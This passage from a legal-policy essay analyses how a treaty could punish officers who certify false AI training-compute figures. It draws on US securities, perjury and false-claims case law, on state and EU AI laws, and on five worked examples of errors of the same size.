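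About a week later the SEC was preparing to pursue him in a civil case for $786 million, according to Accounting Today's *SEC poised to file civil charges against Scrushy*. In 2009 an Alabama judge, applying the lower civil standard of proof, held him liable for about $2.9 billion in a shareholder lawsuit. Scrushy did go to prison, but for bribing a former governor of Alabama, which had nothing to do with the certificates. The Department of Justice announced the bribery conviction in 2006.

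The jury didn't have to explain its verdict, and one trial can't show how well the law works. But nobody seriously disputed that HealthSouth's accounts were false. The main question was whether the man who signed them knew, and the main witnesses had admitted taking part in the fraud and could hope for lighter sentences. Prosecutors could easily have the same difficulty proving that someone who signed a false compute figure knew it was false.

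### Signatures from the engineers

An executive can't personally check every account in a large company, so many companies ask managers to sign internal certificates for the parts they know, a practice called sub-certification. Sarbanes-Oxley doesn't require it, but it helps officers meet their duty under section 302 to make sure important information reaches them.

For compute, one engineer could certify the list of data centres and chip-hours, another the utilisation, and a third the formula. A fourth could certify which phases of training and which synthetic data the total includes. Each should also list what she didn't check. Otherwise the engineer responsible for chip-hours may assume that a rented data centre is on someone else's list. One person should therefore certify that the whole set is complete.

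Sub-certificates can also shield the officer too well. Scrushy's defence was that his subordinates had deceived him, and signed certificates from them might have made it even stronger. The officer should be able to rely on an engineer's signature only if she has no good reason to doubt it. A treaty also needs an offence for anyone who knowingly gives the officer false information, to cover cases where an engineer invents a utilisation figure and the officer innocently signs the total.

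### When ignorance is no excuse

An officer might try to avoid liability by making sure nobody tells her bad news. American courts have long treated such deliberate ignorance as equivalent to knowledge. In 1899 the Supreme Court considered a law against "willfully" certifying a cheque when the customer didn't have enough money to cover it. The Court said that a bank officer would break this law if he purposely kept himself ignorant of the customer's balance.

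The modern test for wilful blindness comes from *Global-Tech*. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, copied a deep fryer bought overseas, where products usually carry no American patent markings. It then asked a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any patents, without telling him it was a copy. The Supreme Court could see no reason for hiding this except to be able to deny knowledge later. The Court held that Pentalpha was wilfully blind because it believed there was a high probability that the fryer was patented and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it.

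Similarly, an outside expert's approval of a company's compute formula wouldn't protect an officer who hired the expert but withheld the chips' counter readings, which she expected to show a higher total.

The Court rejected a lower court's looser test, under which "deliberate indifference" to a known risk was enough. Wilful blindness requires active steps to avoid learning the truth. An officer who receives a vague warning and does nothing may therefore be only reckless, in which case she wouldn't be guilty under a law that requires knowledge.

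Justice Kennedy dissented, arguing that wilful blindness isn't knowledge and that judges shouldn't extend a law by analogy, even if wilful blindness is as blameworthy as knowledge. He also pointed out that someone can think a violation highly probable and still conclude that there isn't one. An officer whose engineers say the software is probably wrong may still sincerely trust it. A treaty could meet both concerns by making wilful blindness an explicit part of the offence, with an exception for an officer who actually believed the figure was right.

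### Whether an estimate can be a lie

The leading U.S. case on statements of opinion is the Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers Dist. Council Constr. Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, told investors that it believed its contracts were legal. The government later sued it over payments from drug makers, and pension funds that had bought its shares sued as well.

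The Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. If a chief executive says "I believe our TVs have the highest resolution on the market" without knowing that a competitor has just released a better one, her statement is still true, because she believes it.

But an opinion can still get the speaker into legal trouble if she doesn't hold it, if she supports it with a false fact, or if it misleads by leaving out how she formed it. For instance, when a company says it believes its conduct is lawful, investors would expect it to have made some meaningful legal inquiry and not to have received contrary advice from its own lawyers.

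A compute total is a fact, but the officer can only estimate it. Suppose she certifies, "We estimate that the model took 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, based on complete logs from all sites." This would be false if the company's own best estimate at the time was 1.1 × 10^25, or if the logs were incomplete. A later count of 1.1 × 10^25 wouldn't by itself make it false. The statement would be misleading if nobody had checked the formula, or if her engineers had advised her that the figure was too low.

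The person certifying the figure wouldn't have to mention every doubt. The Court said that an opinion isn't necessarily misleading just because it leaves out a fact that points the other way. The certificate can omit the disagreement if six engineers favour a utilisation of 36% and one favours 37%, but not if four of the seven favour 44%.

Applying *Omnicare* to a certificate that carries criminal penalties requires caution for two reasons. First, the pension funds sued under a law that makes companies liable for misleading omissions without proof of intent, which would be a harsh basis for a prison sentence. A treaty should require proof that the officer knew what she had left out. Second, the Court asked what a reasonable investor would expect, but inspectors, unlike investors, can demand the working papers.

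The Court also discussed a rare case in which a speaker thinks she is lying but happens to be right. Suppose an officer believes the total is 1.1 × 10^25 but certifies 9 × 10^24, and a better measurement later confirms 9 × 10^24. She would not be liable under the securities law, because nobody is likely to be harmed. This seems too lenient for compute figures. The inspectors needed to know that the company thought it had broken the limit, and the officer hid that from them.

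### True answers that mislead

American perjury law protects some misleading answers. Samuel Bronston was asked in a bankruptcy hearing whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had once had one. That was true, but Bronston had also had a personal account, which he didn't mention. Chief Justice Burger, writing for a unanimous Court in *Bronston v. United States* (1973), held that a literally true answer isn't perjury, even if the witness meant to mislead. The questioning lawyer has to notice the evasion and press for a better answer. The Department of Justice's *Perjury Cases* explains that the jury must consider whether the witness believed his answer, not whether he intended to mislead.

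In 2025 the Supreme Court applied similar reasoning in *Thompson v. United States*. It held that the crime of making a false statement to influence certain financial institutions and agencies doesn't cover statements that are misleading but true.

An officer could try the same thing with compute. Asked for a model's training compute, she might write, "The pre-training run took 9 × 10^24 FLOP." If reinforcement learning took another 2 × 10^24 FLOP, her answer is true but misleading. She might escape punishment under a law that covered only false statements.

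The reasoning in *Bronston* applies poorly to a certificate, though, because a lawyer can immediately ask a witness another question, while an inspector may not read the certificate for weeks. The simplest remedy is a form with a separate line for each phase of training and a statement that the total includes every operation the convention covers. The officer would then have to write something false to leave out the reinforcement learning. A treaty could also prohibit misleading statements, but it should cover only those meant to mislead, since almost any short technical summary could mislead someone.

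### Unclear rules and what the officer believed

Some counting rules will have more than one reasonable reading. *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu Inc.* (2023) concerned a similarly vague phrase, the "usual and customary" price, which was the most that American health programmes would pay a pharmacy for a drug. According to the whistleblowers who sued, the pharmacy chain Safeway charged $10 in 94% of its cash sales of a cholesterol drug over several years, but reported prices as high as $108. Executives at SuperValu, another chain, described its discount scheme in emails as a "stealthy approach".

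A lower court had ruled for the companies because a reasonable person could have read the phrase as meaning the full retail price. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that what mattered was what the companies believed when they submitted their claims, not what someone else might have thought or what their lawyers came up with later. An honest misreading might have been forgivable, but the companies could not rely on one they had never believed.

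The Court compared this to a driver who sees the sign "Drive Only Reasonable Speeds". The sign is vague, but if a police officer has already told the driver that anything over 50 mph is unreasonable, the driver can't defend going 80 by saying that other people might have read the sign differently.

If a compute officer was unsure whether a rule covered some synthetic data, her emails would therefore matter more than her lawyers' arguments at trial. But *SuperValu* was a civil case under the False Claims Act, which also covers recklessness. Criminal courts are more reluctant to punish people for breaking unclear rules. In *United States v. Whiteside* (2002), a federal appeals court overturned two hospital executives' convictions over how they had classified a debt in a report to Medicare, because the rules didn't clearly forbid that classification.

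The fairest solution is to let the officer state on the certificate how she interpreted the rule, or ask the treaty body for a ruling before she signs. The rule's vagueness is a poor excuse if she writes to a colleague that inspectors would probably count the data and then leaves it out without saying so.

### False statements under existing AI laws

None of the main AI laws provides for imprisoning an officer over a false compute figure. The table compares their penalties for false statements with those of section 906.

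| Law | Statements covered | State of mind | Maximum penalty | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 906 | Financial reports | Knowledge | $5 million and 20 years in prison | The officer |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risk and the developer's safety framework | Exempt if in good faith and reasonable | $1 million per violation | Large developers |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | The same | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Large developers |
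| EU AI Act | Information supplied to the Commission | Intent or negligence | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer |

The exception in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* covers only statements that are both honest and reasonable. A sincere but unreasonable belief doesn't protect a developer, so in practice the standard is close to negligence. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also applies to smaller frontier developers, but the penalty clause, California's *Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025), mentions only large ones. A false compute figure could fall under the ban if a developer used it as evidence about risk, for example by claiming that its model was safe because it was trained with less compute than earlier models.

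Both states softened their rules before they took effect. California's legislators added the good-faith exception to the bill and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. New York's 2025 version prohibited "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements, according to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amended act no longer requires knowledge, but its penalties are a tenth as large. This combination is sensible, because a state can reasonably punish carelessness if the punishment is small.

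The RAISE Act has another penalty that doesn't depend on state of mind. According to the text from the New York State Senate, a developer that fails to correct false information in its disclosure statement can be fined $1,000 a day after a hearing. That is only $365,000 a year, but the total grows until the developer corrects the statement. A similar daily fine would suit a compute register.

The European law is the strictest of the three AI laws, and the only one that clearly covers a false compute figure, for instance in a reply to a request for information. *Article 101* lets the European Commission fine a developer that "intentionally or negligently" supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €10 billion is €300 million. The error doesn't have to be material, though the Commission must take the gravity and duration of the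 infringement into account. The fine falls on the company, and the person who approved the figure may not be penalized.

### A sequence for sorting errors

A treaty could use five questions to separate errors from crimes. This suggested sequence combines tests from several fields, but no existing law or treaty proposal contains it.

1. Did the company count the operations that the convention requires? If the rule was unclear and the certificate disclosed how the company read it, the treaty body should settle the meaning and nobody should be punished for the figure.
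2. Is the gap within the tolerance for measurement uncertainty? If so, the figure was an acceptable estimate. A missing data centre or a wrong formula gets no help from the tolerance.
3. Was the error material? If not, the company only has to correct the figure.
4. Did the officer report it in time, before inspectors contacted the company about that model? If so, she should not face criminal charges for an honest or careless error.
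5. What did she know when she signed? A reasonable error should bring no penalty, and negligence a civil fine for the company. A reckless officer should pay a civil penalty herself and lose the right to certify. Knowledge or wilful blindness should lead to prosecution.

The fifth question is the hardest, and it comes last because answering it requires private messages and interviews. In most cases inspectors would never reach it. But if they find good evidence of a deliberate lie at any stage, they should go straight to it. Otherwise an officer could lie safely by keeping the error within the tolerance.

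### Five errors of the same size

Suppose five officers each certify 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP under a limit of 10^25, and the true total each time is 1.2 × 10^25. Each certified figure is 25% below the true total. As a share of the certified figure, the gap is 33%, just outside even the Commission's 30% margin. All five errors are material because they hide a breach, although in the second case this depends on how the treaty body reads the rule.

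| Cause | Corrected in time? | State of mind | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula bug | No | Reasonable error or negligence | No penalty, or a fine for the company |
| Disputed rule on synthetic data | No | Depends on what she believed and disclosed | From no penalty to prosecution |
| Ignored internal warning | No | Recklessness or wilful blindness | A personal civil penalty, or prosecution |
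| Deliberately low utilisation | No | Knowledge | Prosecution |
| Formula bug, promptly reported | Yes | Reasonable error or negligence | No criminal charge and little or no fine |

In the first case, the company's software uses a formula that leaves out a quarter of the operations, much like the errors NVIDIA found in its own records. The officer asked three engineers to check the total, and all three used the same software. The company was negligent if the treaty required it to compare the total with the chips' counters and it didn't. If it did make the comparison, and a faulty counter happened to give the same total as the formula, the error was reasonable.

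In the second case, the company used 3 × 10^24 FLOP to generate synthetic data and then rejected the whole batch. The officer left this compute out of the total as a failed experiment, but inspectors say it was part of normal data selection. If she believed the exemption applied and listed the 3 × 10^24 FLOP as an exclusion, she and the inspectors disagree about the rule. If she hid the same amount because she expected inspectors to count it, she knowingly certified a false total.

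In the third case, an engineer emails the officer to warn her that the logs of a large data centre seem to be missing. If she reads the email and signs anyway, she is reckless. If she replies "please don't look into this any further", she has probably crossed into wilful blindness. If she hadn't read the email when she signed, she may have been only negligent, or not at fault at all if it had arrived just a minute before. Inspectors would need the email system's records as well as the message to establish when it arrived and whether she had read it.

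In the fourth case, the chips could have performed 2.5 × 10^25 operations at full speed, and complete logs show an average utilisation of 48%. The officer tells her staff to use 36%. This is the clearest crime of the five cases, but the certificate looks like the others because 36% is an ordinary utilisation. The evidence would have to come from the logs, her instruction and any rejected estimates. If she had picked 36% from an honest range of 36% to 60%, the figure would still be false as a statement of the company's central estimate, but her intent would be harder to prove.

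In the fifth case, an engineer finds the same formula bug a month after the officer signed. The officer tells inspectors within two business days and files a corrected total within 14. She is not criminally liable, but her company has still trained a model 20% over the limit and may have to stop using it.

### Whether anyone would be convicted

One objection to requiring knowledge is that prosecutors could hardly ever prove it. The Scrushy prosecution failed even though many lawyers had thought the case ideal for a false-certification charge, according to The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected*. Technical evidence might make a compute case even harder, since a jury would have to understand why an officer should have doubted a utilisation of 36%.

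The objection is largely right about convictions, but the certificate can make knowledge easier to prove. It could require an officer to certify specific facts about what she did, such as "I asked the engineers whether anyone had produced a higher estimate, and the annex lists every one they reported." If she never asked, she has lied about her own conduct and can't blame the software. Prosecutors wouldn't have to show what she thought about utilisation. Such a statement would also cover an officer who passively ignores a risk, whom the *Global-Tech* test would probably miss.

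Civil penalties would deal with many of the cases where a crime can't be proved. Scrushy's acquittal didn't prevent civil cases over the same fraud, in which the plaintiffs had less to prove. Inspectors of compute figures could likewise fine the company and bar the officer from certifying again, without having to prove a crime.

Making recklessness a crime would produce more convictions. There is a case for it if a treaty is meant to prevent a catastrophe, because an officer who ignores a credible warning about a forbidden training run may do as much harm as one who lies. But jurors who know that a model exceeded the limit may easily believe that the warning was obvious. It seems better to begin with civil penalties for recklessness and make it a crime only if officers keep ignoring warnings.

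### Whether anyone would agree to sign

The opposite objection is that if carelessness could lead to prison, capable people would refuse to sign the figures. The company might then give the job to a junior employee who needs the money and has no power to demand the logs. A treaty can partly prevent this by requiring the signer to have authority over the training run, but it can't make a good candidate accept. Reserving prison for signers who knew the figure was false or were wilfully blind removes most of the risk for an officer who asks questions and writes down the answers.

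Officers might also protect themselves by saying less. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that the law's ban on false statements gives AI companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. This is only a prediction, but it is plausible for voluntary statements. A compute certificate would be compulsory, so officers couldn't avoid making a statement.

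An officer who fears prosecution might exaggerate. If her best estimate is 6 × 10^24 FLOP, she might certify 7.2 × 10^24, since nobody is likely to prosecute her for reporting too much. But other rules may depend on her figure. Under the Commission's one-third rule for modified models, for example, the inflated figure would raise another company's allowance from 2.0 × 10^24 to 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Regulators who track the growth of AI would also get the wrong numbers.

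Exaggeration is less of a problem close to a limit. An officer with an estimate of 9 × 10^24 can't add 20% without certifying a breach, so to keep that margin she would have to ask her company to train less. Training less is a loss to the company, but it also makes an accidental breach less likely. Away from the limit, the treaty should require a central estimate, biased neither up nor down, and let the officer state her uncertainty on a separate line, so that she can be as cautious as she likes about the error without distorting the total.
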